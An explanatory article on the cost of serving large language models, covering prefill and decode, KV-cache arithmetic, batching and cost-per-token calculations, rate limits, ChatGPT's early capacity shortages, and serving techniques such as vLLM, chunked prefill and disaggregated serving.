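# The cost of serving large AI models, and how it shapes the reliability, capacity and pricing of hosted services

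## What it costs to answer one request

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's machines, and customers use it over the internet, through a chat page or an interface that lets other programs send it text. Most of these services use large language models, which respond to text by calculating with billions of learned numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets the weights before the model is released. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, or serving, and it continues for as long as people use the model.

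Answering one more request with a large AI model costs more than one more use of most software. A news site can send the same page to another reader for a tiny fraction of a cent. A reply from a large model ties up some of the most expensive chips on sale, often for a few seconds and sometimes for hours on a long task. Providers' costs therefore grow with use, and a provider that gains customers must also find machines to serve them. According to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), total spending on inference has matched the original training cost and in some cases exceeded it.

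Providers measure this work in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Most price lists quote dollars per million tokens, with a higher rate for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. Much of that difference comes from how the hardware handles a request.

### From arrival to last token

When a customer pastes in a long contract and asks about one clause, the provider's software checks the account, converts the text into tokens and sends the request to a group of accelerators that holds a copy of the model. Accelerators are chips built to do large amounts of arithmetic, and the most common are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. If the group has no room, the request waits in a queue.

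The next stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole input in one parallel pass and produces the first token of the answer. Decode then produces the rest, one token per step, because each token depends on the ones before it. The server streams tokens to the customer as the model produces them. Decode stops when the model produces an end-of-answer marker or reaches a length limit. The server then frees the request's place.

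Both phases use the same weights, but they strain different parts of the hardware. The weights are stored in memory chips beside the processor, which has to fetch them before it can use them in calculations. Fetching and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes.

In prefill, the processor fetches each weight once and applies it to every token of the prompt. Schreiber, in *Inference Performance from First Principles*, an explainer for the AI company Aleph Alpha, gives the example of a 512-token prompt, where each fetched weight is used for 512 tokens and arithmetic limits the speed. In decode, a lone request has only one new token to process, so each fetched weight is used for one multiplication and one addition. Most of the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can supply data, limits the speed. For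 Alibaba's Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) puts the bytes moved per operation roughly 100 times higher in decode than in prefill.

The rule holds less well at the extremes. In the modelling behind *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, prompts of around 64 tokens were too short to make full use of the arithmetic units, and memory bandwidth began to affect prefill as well. Decode came closer to being limited by arithmetic when the server handled very many requests together.

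### What the KV cache stores

In each of its layers, a model uses a mechanism called attention to compare the new token with every earlier token and draw in information from the relevant ones. Each earlier token contributes two lists of numbers: a key, which the model matches against the new token, and a value, which carries the information. These keys and values do not change as the answer grows, so the server computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Prefill adds the prompt's entries to the cache, and each decode step reads the whole cache and adds one entry.

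Without the cache, the server would have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The price of that saving is accelerator memory, and the amount follows from the design of the model:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number × tokens

A model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, storing one byte per number, needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes of memory for each token (about three quarters of a word). The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. A context (the prompt plus the answer so far) of 8,192 tokens needs 1.34 gigabytes.

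Designers can shrink the cache considerably by having groups of attention heads share keys and values. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, gave every head its own. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that its cache takes up 19.3 gigabytes for about 4,000 tokens at two bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which uses sharing, needs 1.3 gigabytes for the same length.

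### Why batching lowers the cost

A server decodes many requests together as a batch so that they share the time spent fetching weights. It reads the weights once per step and uses them to write one token for every request in the batch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) likens this to filling many orders with a single trip to a warehouse. Under continuous batching, now the usual method, requests can join or leave the batch between steps.

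The saving from batching does not extend to the KV caches. Each request has its own conversation, so the server must read each cache separately at every step, and the total reading time grows with the number and length of the requests.

Two formulas turn this into money. The first is bookkeeping:

cost per token = hourly machine cost ÷ tokens produced per hour

The second gives the least time that a decode step can take:

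least step time = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ compute rate)

*Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) applies the second formula to a 70-billion-parameter model on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU released in 2022. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the model occupies 70 gigabytes. The chip reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass over the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, and a single user can get at most 48 tokens per second.

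### A worked example

Providers usually spread a model of this size over several chips, which gives more bandwidth and more room for caches. Suppose a provider rents a server with eight H100s at $4 per GPU-hour, or $32 per hour for the server. The model has the dimensions given above and is dense, meaning that it uses all of its weights for every token. Each request carries 8,192 tokens of context, and both weights and cache use one byte per number.

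For a batch of one request:

1. The server reads 70 gigabytes of weights and 1.34 gigabytes of cache, 71.34 gigabytes in all.
2. Eight chips together read 8 × 3.35 = 26.8 terabytes per second, so the reading takes 2.66 milliseconds.
3. The arithmetic comes to about two operations per weight, or 140 billion. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, a figure that assumes a regular pattern of zeros among the weights. Ordinary dense weights get half of that, about 1,979 trillion per chip and 15.8 quadrillion for eight. The arithmetic takes about a hundredth of a millisecond.
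4. Reading is the slower job. One token every 2.66 milliseconds makes 376 per second, or 1.35 million per hour.
5. $32 ÷ 1.35 million tokens is about $24 per million output tokens.

For a batch of 64, the server still reads 70 gigabytes of weights, plus 85.9 gigabytes for the 64 caches. Reading all 155.9 gigabytes takes 5.82 milliseconds. The arithmetic grows 64-fold but still takes only about 0.6 milliseconds, so memory remains the limit. Each step now yields 64 tokens, or 11,000 per second and 39.6 million per hour. Since the machine's rent is unchanged, the cost falls to about $0.81 per million tokens, some 29 times less than for a single request.

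| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Least step time | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 2.7 ms | 376 | 376 | $23.66 |
| 8 | 81 GB | 3.0 ms | 332 | 2,655 | $3.35 |
| 64 | 156 GB | 5.8 ms | 172 | 11,002 | $0.81 |
| 256 | 414 GB | 15.4 ms | 65 | 16,589 | $0.54 |

Increasing the batch size lowers the cost per token by less and less. As long as memory is the limit, the cost per million tokens in this example is $23.22 divided by the batch size, for the weights, plus a fixed $0.45 for the cache, so no batch can bring it below 45 cents. Memory capacity also caps the batch size. The eight chips hold 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves room beside the weights for about 420 such requests. Larger batches also slow each user's stream, so every provider has to balance speed against cost.

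The cost of producing a token depends heavily on context length. When conversations are so short that the caches hardly matter, larger batches keep lowering the cost per token until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Erdil's formula puts that point at a batch size equal to the bytes per weight times the compute rate, divided by twice the bandwidth. For the H100 at 8 bits, that is a batch of about 295, at which a million tokens would cost about 8 cents. So a token at the end of a long conversation costs several times as much to produce as one near the start of a short one, although customers pay the same for both under a flat price per token.

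The cost per token is proportional to the rent. Four dollars an hour is a round figure, on the high side for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At $2.74, the batch of 64 would cost 55 cents per million tokens. Owning the GPUs can look cheaper still. NVIDIA's *LLM Inference Benchmarking* uses an example server with eight GPUs that costs $320,000, lasts four years and needs $7,500 a year for hosting and software, which works out at about $1.25 per GPU-hour. That estimate looks optimistic, because its hosting allowance of $3,000 a year would barely cover the electricity for eight chips at 700 watts each, even at six cents per kilowatt-hour.

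### What the lower bound leaves out

The $0.81 is a minimum for decode alone, on a machine that is always processing 64 requests at once. Real costs are higher for several reasons, whose effects can be roughly estimated.

Prefill is the first omission, and it is a large one when prompts are long. *How fast can an LLM go?* divides operations by compute rate and gets about 37 milliseconds for a 1,024-token prompt to a 70-billion-parameter model, on hardware with a quarter of the example's compute rate. The same method gives about 84 milliseconds for 8,192 tokens on the eight H100s. That comes to roughly 9 cents per million input tokens, a ninth of the output cost at a batch of 64, which largely explains why providers charge less for input. But prompts are often much longer than answers. If the customer with the contract sends 8,000 tokens and gets 500 back, prefill takes more of the server's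 time than decode (84 milliseconds against 45, with decode time divided across the batch). A provider that assigned the whole cost to output would have to count $2.29 per million output tokens instead of $0.81.

Communication between chips adds to the cost. When eight chips share one model, each holds a slice of every layer, and they must exchange partial results before continuing. Erdil's estimate of the delay, derived from the code of NVIDIA's communication software, works out to about 15 microseconds for an exchange among eight chips in one server. With two exchanges in each of 80 layers, that adds 2.4 milliseconds to every step. This nearly doubles the cost at a batch size of one, to about $45 per million tokens, and raises the cost at a batch size of 64 to about $1.15.

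Software also falls short of the rated speeds. Schreiber cites a well-tuned matrix routine that reaches about 1,550 of the H100's 1,980 trillion operations per second, and the processor that schedules the work adds further delays. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *INFERENCE-FLEET-SIM*, a tool for deciding how many GPUs a service needs. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, they assume a step time of 4 milliseconds plus 0.32 milliseconds for each request in the batch. At 64 requests that is 24.5 milliseconds, more than four times the bound, and on a server costing $32 an hour it would mean about $3.40 per million tokens. They calibrated these constants by hand for planning, not for the example's exact set-up, so the $3.40 indicates only the rough scale of the cost.

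Treating the model as dense is a simplification that can have the opposite effect. By Schreiber's account, most new large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of each layer into many small sub-networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Such a model does far less arithmetic per token than its size suggests. It also needs larger batches to achieve the full savings, because a big batch uses nearly all the experts, so the server has to read nearly all the weights while each expert processes only a fraction of the requests. Serving these models can still be very cheap. NVIDIA quotes a benchmark from April 2026 in which H100s served GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model of this type, for about $0.09 per million tokens at 66 tokens per second for each user.

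The cost floor leaves out idle time, which can add more to the cost than everything else it omits. The operator pays rent on a machine whether or not requests arrive, so the cost per token is inversely proportional to utilization, the share of the machine's possible output that it actually delivers over a period. At 50% utilization each token costs twice the floor, and at 10% it costs ten times the floor.

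Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the effect directly. He sent requests of 512 input tokens to an H100 at rates from 1 to 200 per second, with answers of 256 tokens, and divided the hourly price of $6.98 by the number of output tokens produced per hour. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the one in the example, a million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request per second, $0.79 at ten and $0.31 once the machine was full. Patil also warns against using the "GPU utilization" reported by NVIDIA's monitoring tool to judge how much of the machine's capacity is in use. It measures the share of time in which the chip is running anything at all, so a single request can push that reading up while the machine delivers a few percent of its possible output.

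Patil used random text and switched off the reuse of repeated prompts, so his absolute costs are higher than those of a well-tuned service. These choices have less effect on the ratio between costs on a nearly empty machine and a full one, because at one request per second the cost is almost entirely rent.

### How services measure speed

Running a server closer to full capacity lowers the cost of each request but makes users wait longer. Patil's server reached its lowest cost per request at 100 requests per second, and at that load half of the users waited more than 2.5 seconds for the first word. Providers need terms to specify how much delay they will tolerate, and a few recur in contracts and engineering papers.

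Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first output. It consists of the time in the queue, the prefill and one decode step, so it grows with the length of the prompt even on an empty machine. For live chat, NVIDIA's benchmarking guide suggests an average of 250 milliseconds or less. Time per output token is the gap between each later token and the one before it. It depends mainly on the step time, which in turn depends on the batch. In the idealized batch of 64, a 500-token answer finishes streaming about 2.9 seconds after its first token, far faster than people read. A program that needs the whole answer before it can act must wait the full time, so it doesn't benefit from streaming.

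The average wait can hide how long the slowest requests take. Schreiber imagines several identical prompts that arrive together, which a server can process all at once or one after another. With ten prompts of 84 milliseconds each, processing them together makes every user wait 840 milliseconds. Processing them one after another lowers the average wait to about 460 milliseconds, but the last user still waits 840. Providers therefore tend to set targets for the slowest few percent of requests.

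A target of this kind is called a service-level objective, or SLO. It might require that 99% of requests start within two seconds, or that the service be available 99.9% of the time. Goodput is the highest rate of requests a system can take while meeting its SLOs. Ali and colleagues define it with limits on both time to first token and time per output token, and 99% of requests must meet each limit. Throughput is the total number of tokens produced per second, however late they arrive.

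Promising quick responses raises the cost per token, because the provider has to leave part of its machines' capacity unused. Patil set a target of 300 milliseconds to the first token and 50 milliseconds per token after that, for 99% of requests. Of the rates he tested, 25 requests per second was the highest at which the small Llama model met this target, and a million tokens cost 18% more at that rate than on the saturated machine. For Mixtral 8x7B, a larger mixture-of-experts model that needed two GPUs, the increase was 91%.

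### How this load differs from web traffic

Operators of ordinary websites have long known how to trade speed against spare capacity. Their methods only partly carry over to large AI models, because a typical web request is small, resembles the others, takes a few milliseconds and leaves almost nothing in memory. When traffic rises, the operator starts another inexpensive virtual machine and sends some of the requests to it.

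Requests to a language model vary in length by orders of magnitude. In a public dataset of chat conversations that Chen and colleagues used, 98.4% of requests fit within 4,096 tokens, while the longest ran to about 65,000. They also built a synthetic workload for coding agents, which work through a task in many steps and carry a growing history along. In that workload, 46% of requests exceed 4,096 tokens and the longest reach 300,000. The cost of generating an answer varies just as widely. At $0.81 per million tokens, decode costs about 0.004 cents for a 50-token reply and about 4 cents for a 50,000-token reply.

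The provider cannot know in advance how expensive a request will be to answer. It can count the prompt's tokens on arrival, but it learns the length of the answer only as the model writes it. A ten-word question may need a one-word answer or a whole computer program, and models that reason before answering may write thousands of tokens that the customer never sees. The provider can cap the length to limit the load on its machines, but this cuts some answers short.

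While it runs, a request also occupies memory that no other request can use. Chen and colleagues estimate that an A100, the H100's predecessor, has room for 128 requests at once if each may need 8,192 tokens, but only 16 if each may need 65,536. A coding task that runs for five minutes holds its memory for that whole time. In their simulation of 24 H100s under the synthetic agent load, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than a second for their first token, even though the fleet ran at only about 30% utilization, because a few long tasks had occupied the slots that short ones needed. Utilization that low would suggest ample room on a web service, so it can mislead an operator here.

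The provider can add machines, but only in large, expensive units. The smallest useful addition to the service in the example is an eight-GPU server at $32 an hour, which earns nothing until it has loaded its copy of the model. Transferring 70 gigabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link takes 56 seconds, and the software still has to start after that. A burst of traffic can be over by then. If no server is available to rent, the provider has to order one and find a building with the power to run it.

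## 2020 to 2023: first paid interfaces and the ChatGPT surge

### Selling GPT-3 by the token

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a private beta of an interface to GPT-3. A customer's program sent text over the internet and got back a continuation. Customers could often set the model a task by including a few worked examples in the prompt, so they could use one service for summaries, translation or search. OpenAI (2020) said it kept the weights on its own machines partly because the models were "very expensive to run", which made them impractical for all but larger companies. It also wanted revenue for its research and the power to cut off customers who misused the model.

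OpenAI began charging for GPT-3 on 1 October 2020. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen had posted the price list on Reddit a month earlier, as Synced (2020) reported, and OpenAI confirmed the four tiers to Tech Monitor (2020). According to Analytics Drift's *A Glimpse At OpenAI's GPT-3 Pricing*, new users got 100,000 tokens free. The $100 monthly plan included 2 million tokens, or about 3,000 pages of text, and the $400 plan included 10 million. Additional tokens cost 8 cents per thousand on the smaller plan and 6 cents on the larger one. Larger users had to negotiate.

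These prices came to $50 and $40 per million tokens within the allowance, and $80 and $60 beyond it. A page of text cost about 3 cents. One observer told Tech Monitor that many of the uses people were excited about looked expensive, and doubted that everyone would pay five or ten cents for an article summary.

Two years later OpenAI had dropped the monthly bundles and charged customers only for what they used. Its *Pricing* page of September 2022 listed Davinci, the company's most powerful model, at $20 per million tokens and Ada, the fastest, at 40 cents.

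### Waste in early serving software

The publicly documented serving systems of those years wasted a good deal of the hardware they ran on. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two causes, one involving time and the other memory.

A simple server started several requests together as a batch and took no others until the whole batch had finished. Suppose four requests need answers of 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens. The longest answer keeps the batch running for 500 steps, which gives 4 × 500 = 2,000 places for output tokens. The four answers fill only 800 of them, leaving 60% unused. A request that arrives just after the start waits all 500 steps, or ten seconds at 20 milliseconds a step.

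Servers wasted memory because their software libraries required each request's KV cache, the stored results for its earlier tokens, to occupy one unbroken stretch of memory. Answer lengths were unknown in advance, so servers reserved enough memory for the longest answer allowed. For OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, the cache takes 800 kilobytes per token. After loading this model, an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory has about 12 gigabytes left for caches, enough for about 15,700 tokens. A server that reserves 2,048 tokens for every request can run seven requests at a time. If each request uses only 300 tokens, the same memory could hold 52.

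Kwon and colleagues profiled existing systems and found that 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held actual token data. The rest was reserved for tokens that might come later or would never come, or lay in gaps between reservations of different sizes.

### Continuous batching

Orca, a serving system from 2022, dealt with the first problem through continuous batching, or iteration-level scheduling, as Kwon and colleagues call it. The server works in a loop:

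1. The server runs one step, which adds a token to every answer in the batch.
2. It removes the answers that have just ended and frees their memory.
3. It admits requests from the queue, as far as memory allows.
4. It runs the next step with the new mix.

In the example above, the 50-token answer finishes at step 50 and another request takes its place at step 51. If the queue never empties, other customers' tokens fill the 1,200 previously wasted places, and the machine does up to 2.5 times as much work. A new request waits one step instead of 500, provided there is memory for its cache. The method also needs special GPU code to process requests of different lengths together without padding the shorter ones.

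### Paged memory

Continuous batching made the memory problem more pressing, since a free place in the batch is useless without room for another cache. Kwon and colleagues adapted their solution from operating systems, which divide memory into small pages and assign them to programs as needed. Their method, PagedAttention, divides the KV cache into blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens. A request's blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records their locations.

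In the paper's example, a server that stores four tokens per block receives a seven-token prompt. It puts the first four tokens in block 7 and the other three in block 1, both of which were free. This leaves one empty slot, which the first decode step fills. The second step needs more room, so the server takes another free block, number 3, and adds it to the table. When the answer ends, the server returns all three blocks to the common pool.

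A request can therefore waste memory only in its last block. With the default block size of 16 tokens, that is at most 15 slots, or 12 megabytes for OPT-13B, whereas the old method could reserve 1.6 gigabytes for a single request. Several answers to the same prompt can also share the prompt's blocks, and the server copies a shared block only when it has to write to it for one of the answers.

The server no longer reserves memory in advance, so it can run out while still generating answers. It then pauses the requests that arrived last and either moves their caches to the host computer's ordinary memory or deletes the caches and recomputes them later. A user may then see an answer stall halfway. Looking up blocks in the table also takes time, and the attention code ran 20% to 26% slower than a highly tuned version without paging.

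Kwon and colleagues built PagedAttention into vLLM, an open-source serving system, and tested it on A100s with OPT models of 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. They took the lengths of prompts and answers from two public datasets, simulated requests arriving at random times, and raised the request rate until delays rose sharply. Orca was not publicly available, so they wrote their own versions of it, which differed in how much memory they reserved. The table gives results for ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

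| System compared with vLLM | How it forms batches | Memory reserved for each request | Request rate vLLM sustained at similar delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FasterTransformer | Whole batches | Maximum length | Up to 22 times as high |
| Orca (Max) | Continuous | Maximum length | 2.7 to 8 times as high |
| Orca (Oracle) | Continuous | Exact length, known in advance | 1.7 to 2.7 times as high |

The last row is the most demanding comparison because it assumes that the length of each answer is known in advance, which it never is on a real server. The first two rows also give a rough estimate of the gain from continuous batching alone, since both systems reserved memory in the same wasteful way. In the case where vLLM beat FasterTransformer by 22 times, it beat Orca (Max) by 2.7 to 8 times, so continuous batching accounts for a factor of roughly three to eight. This estimate comes from the most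 favourable case and relies on a reconstruction of Orca.

Paging helps only when memory limits the batch size. With the 175-billion-parameter model on eight large A100s, 264 gigabytes were free for caches. That was enough for the less wasteful versions of Orca to run large batches of short requests too, so most of vLLM's advantage disappeared on that dataset.

In *vLLM*, the project's launch post of June 2023, Kwon, Li and colleagues reported up to 24 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers, the most popular library for running language models, and up to 3.5 times that of Hugging Face's dedicated serving software, the previous state of the art. They also reported that LMSYS, the research group behind the public chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, had used the software to halve the number of GPUs it needed for live traffic averaging 30,000 requests a day.

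By 2026 continuous batching was the usual way to serve a language model, and most openly available serving software used paged caches. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) lists support for them in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and in FlashAttention-2 and FlashInfer, two widely used attention libraries. It also reports that paged prefill ran up to 37% slower than ordinary prefill in FlashAttention-2 and up to 42% slower in FlashInfer, and that FlashAttention-3 was released without support for paging. The vAttention system allocates memory on demand without PagedAttention, so programmers don't have to rewrite the attention code. On-demand allocation therefore looks more settled than the use of PagedAttention to achieve it. The largest providers keep their serving software private, so outsiders can only guess how closely it resembles vLLM.

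### ChatGPT runs out of machines

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022, before most of this software existed. The service passed a million users in five days and crashed several times in its first days, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Too Popular for Its Own Good*. People who tried to log in saw a notice about "exceptionally high demand" asking them to hang tight. One Monday outage lasted about an hour, and users kept reporting problems for at least eight hours afterwards. Over the following weeks, people who tried the site at busy times often saw the phrase "at capacity".

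The notice was literally true. It appeared when all of OpenAI's GPUs were in use, Evan Morikawa, who led the engineering team behind ChatGPT, told the newsletter writer Gergely in *Scaling ChatGPT*. OpenAI could not buy or rent any more. The team took GPUs wherever Microsoft's cloud service had them, so ChatGPT ran in many regions of the world. The distance to the user mattered little because generating the answer took far longer than sending it.

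In the lecture *PagedAttention & vLLM for Efficient LLM Inference*, Kwon put the capacity of one A100 GPU at less than one request per second for a 13-billion-parameter model. If a million people each send ten messages a day, a chat service receives an average of 116 messages per second. By a rough calculation, it would need well over a hundred A100s even if traffic were perfectly even, and several times more at busy hours. ChatGPT had reached 100 million weekly users by November 2023.

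Morikawa's team also had to learn to tell when a server was full. At first it watched GPU utilization, the measure that Patil warns against. Later it relied on the batch size and the share of cache memory in use. Memory ran short more often than computing power. When memory was short, the servers discarded the caches of conversations that had been idle for a while, and if a user returned to one, the servers had to process the whole conversation again.

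Some failures had causes other than a shortage of GPUs. On 27 February 2023, a faulty database left ChatGPT down or unstable for about three and a half hours. OpenAI's status log, *ChatGPT outage* (2023), shows that the company restored access for paying customers at 5:43 p.m. and for free users 38 minutes later.

### A price for getting in

On 5 December 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would have to charge for ChatGPT at some point because "the compute costs are eye-watering" (Fortune, 2023). Altman put the cost at a couple of cents or more per conversation (Reuters, 2023). That seems plausible given OpenAI's own price for Davinci, which was 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. Tom Goldstein, of the University of Maryland, estimated that the service cost $100,000 a day to run (Fortune, 2023), which would cover five million conversations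 at 2 cents each. Both figures are rough estimates, and neither comes from financial accounts.

OpenAI introduced a paid tier of ChatGPT, at $20 a month, on 1 February 2023. The first benefit listed in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) was access "even during peak times"; subscribers also got faster responses and early access to new features. Datanami's *You Can Now Get Priority Access to ChatGPT for $20 a Month* (2023) noted that the site turned free users away when it was short of capacity, so subscribers were paying largely for priority. At 2 cents per conversation, $20 covered the computing for a thousand conversations a month, or 33 a day, and most subscribers therefore probably cost OpenAI less than they paid.

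In March 2023 OpenAI began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* said "system-wide optimizations" had cut ChatGPT's cost by 90% since December, but didn't say what they were. The new price was $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models, according to Search Engine Journal. Customers of the smaller GPT-3 plan had paid 25 times as much per token in 2020.

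The shortage continued despite cheaper tokens because OpenAI released a more demanding model, GPT-4, in the same month. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4* quoted the company's warning that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". Only subscribers could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, and OpenAI capped their messages. SlashGear's *ChatGPT Servers Go Down Again, New User Signups Suspended* reported that the cap fell from 100 messages every four hours to 50, and then to 25 every three hours, which cut the hourly allowance by two thirds within days of the launch. On 20 March the service went down after what OpenAI called an unintentional reduction in capacity, and the site stopped accepting upgrades to Plus.

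OpenAI later raised the cap to 40 messages every three hours. Some subscribers offered to pay more for a higher cap. The caps were mainly due to "compute scarcity", according to a reply on the company's behalf in the thread *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*.

### How rate limits work

A message cap is a simple kind of rate limit. Developers who use a model through the programming interface usually have two limits, one on requests per minute and one on tokens per minute, and they have to stop when they reach either one. OpenAI gives the example of a customer with limits of 20 requests and 150,000 tokens. If the customer sends 20 requests of 100 tokens each, they reach the request limit after using only 2,000 tokens.

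Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, enforces its limits with a common method called a token bucket, which Anthropic's *Rate limits* page describes. The "tokens" in the name are permits, and a permit can stand for a request or for a token of text. The bucket holds a fixed number of permits and refills at a steady rate:

permits available = the smaller of (bucket size) and (permits left + refill rate × seconds passed)

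Suppose a customer may use 60,000 text tokens per minute. The bucket holds 60,000 permits and gains 1,000 per second.

1. After a quiet minute the bucket is full. A request of 50,000 tokens goes through and leaves 10,000 permits.
2. Five seconds later there are 15,000. A request of 30,000 tokens arrives, and the server rejects it with an error and tells the customer's program to try again in 15 seconds.
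3. Fifteen seconds later the bucket holds 30,000 permits. The request goes through and empties it.

The refill rate limits the customer's long-run use, and the bucket size limits how much can arrive at once. A provider that wants smoother traffic can make the bucket smaller. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is well within the limit.

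Limiting only the number of requests would protect a fleet poorly, because requests differ so much in size. Suppose two customers each send 60 requests per minute to the 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s from the earlier example, where prefill of 8,192 tokens takes about 84 milliseconds. If one customer's prompts are 500 tokens long, prefill takes about 0.3 seconds of the server's time each minute. If the other's are 100,000 tokens long, it takes about 61 seconds. Prefill for the second customer would use all of the server's time, leaving none for generating any output, even though both customers send the same number of requests.

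Token limits reflect the real load much more closely, but the provider has to apply them before it knows how long the answer will be. OpenAI counts the larger of the maximum length the customer has set and its own estimate of the request's size. A customer who allows 4,000 tokens and gets 200 therefore uses up far more of the limit than necessary. Anthropic has separate limits for input and output and counts output tokens as the model produces them.

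Both kinds of limit apply to each customer separately, so the whole fleet can still fill up when many customers are busy at once. Anthropic describes its limits as the most a customer may use and doesn't guarantee that this much will be available. OpenAI has a separate error message for an overloaded model, which customers can receive while well within their limits. OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic may grow. Customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute should add no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

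In November 2023, a week after OpenAI's first developer conference, Altman announced that the company would stop accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, because the surge in use "has exceeded our capacity", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023) reported. Morikawa told Gergely that before joining OpenAI he was used to keeping processors about 80% busy and adding machines from a cloud that never seemed to run out. Neither practice worked at OpenAI, where the number of GPUs it could get limited how many people it could serve.

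## 2023 to 2024: splitting the work, reusing it and pricing it by urgency

Continuous batching lets a new request join a running batch, but the request first needs a prefill, which takes far longer than a decode step. Many serving systems in 2023 ran the whole prefill immediately, without splitting it up, so every user who was already receiving an answer had to wait. On the eight-H100 server from the earlier example, a decode step for 64 users takes about 6 milliseconds, while the prefill of another customer's 100,000-token document would pause all 64 answers for about a second.

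Engineers call the pause a generation stall. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports stalls of several seconds when vLLM served a 34-billion-parameter model on two A100s. Going back to whole batches would avoid the stalls but waste capacity again. Researchers found it better to cut the prefill into pieces or move it to other machines.

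### Prefill in chunks

*SARATHI* (2023) introduced chunked prefill, and Sarathi-Serve developed it into a scheduler for live traffic. The method uses the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. Each step has a budget of tokens, which the server spends in a fixed order:

1. It sets aside one token for every answer in progress.
2. It adds the next chunk of any prompt that it has already started to process.
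3. It admits new prompts, or the first chunks of them, until the budget runs out.

Suppose the budget is 512 tokens and 64 answers are in progress. That leaves 448 tokens per step for prefill, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes 19 steps. By the earlier formulas, each step needs about 5 milliseconds of arithmetic, which fits within the 5.8 milliseconds that the server spends reading weights and caches anyway. In this ideal case, the 64 answers don't slow down, and the new user waits about 110 milliseconds for a first token instead of 84. On real servers, the mixed steps take somewhat longer than pure decode steps.

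Smaller chunks give smoother streams but add work, because the server has to reread the cache of all earlier chunks for each new one. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, chunks of 512 tokens increased prefill time by up to about 25%, while chunks of 2,048 added almost nothing. Because GPUs divide matrices into tiles of fixed size, a chunk of 257 tokens in some cases made prefill 32% slower than a chunk of 256.

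Capacity here means the highest request rate at which 99% of the gaps between tokens stay under a limit. Compared with vLLM at the time, Sarathi-Serve raised capacity by up to 2.6 times for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 and 3.7 times for a 34-billion-parameter model. For Falcon-180B, split across two machines, the gain reached 5.6 times, partly because chunks of equal size stopped one machine from idling while the other finished a long prefill. The gain depends on how strict the limit is. With a limit of one second between tokens, it was only 1.65 times for the 34-billion-parameter model.

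### Prefill on separate machines

Chunking leaves both phases competing for the same chips. *Splitwise* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) and *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave each phase its own GPUs. One group of GPUs processes the prompt, produces the first token and passes the KV cache to the other group, which generates the rest of the answer. Each group holds its own copy of the weights, and the operator can choose the size of each group separately.

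Zhong and colleagues show the potential gain with a 13-billion-parameter model, prompts of 512 tokens and answers of 64. An A100 that handled both phases could serve about 1.6 requests per second while keeping 90% of them within the limits on both delays. An A100 that did only prefill could serve 5.6, and one that did only decode could serve 10. Two GPUs for prefill and one for decode could therefore serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU that handled both phases.

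In tests on 32 A100s, the full DistServe system sustained 2 to 4.6 times vLLM's request rate for chat, 5.7 times for code completion and 4.3 times for summarization. Against DeepSpeed-MII, a rival system that already chunked its prefills, DistServe's advantage fell to 1.6 times for code completion and 1.8 times for summarization, though it reached 7.4 times in one of the chat tests.

Separating prefill from decode means the cache must be transferred between GPUs. The 1.34-gigabyte cache from the earlier example would take about 0.43 seconds to cross the 25-gigabit-per-second links between the test machines. Zhong and colleagues avoided those links by pairing prefill and decode GPUs inside the same machine, and transfers then took less than 0.1% of the total time. They also warn that faults can spread, because a failed decode group can stall every prefill group that depends on it. When each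 replica handles whole requests, a failure usually leaves the other replicas running.

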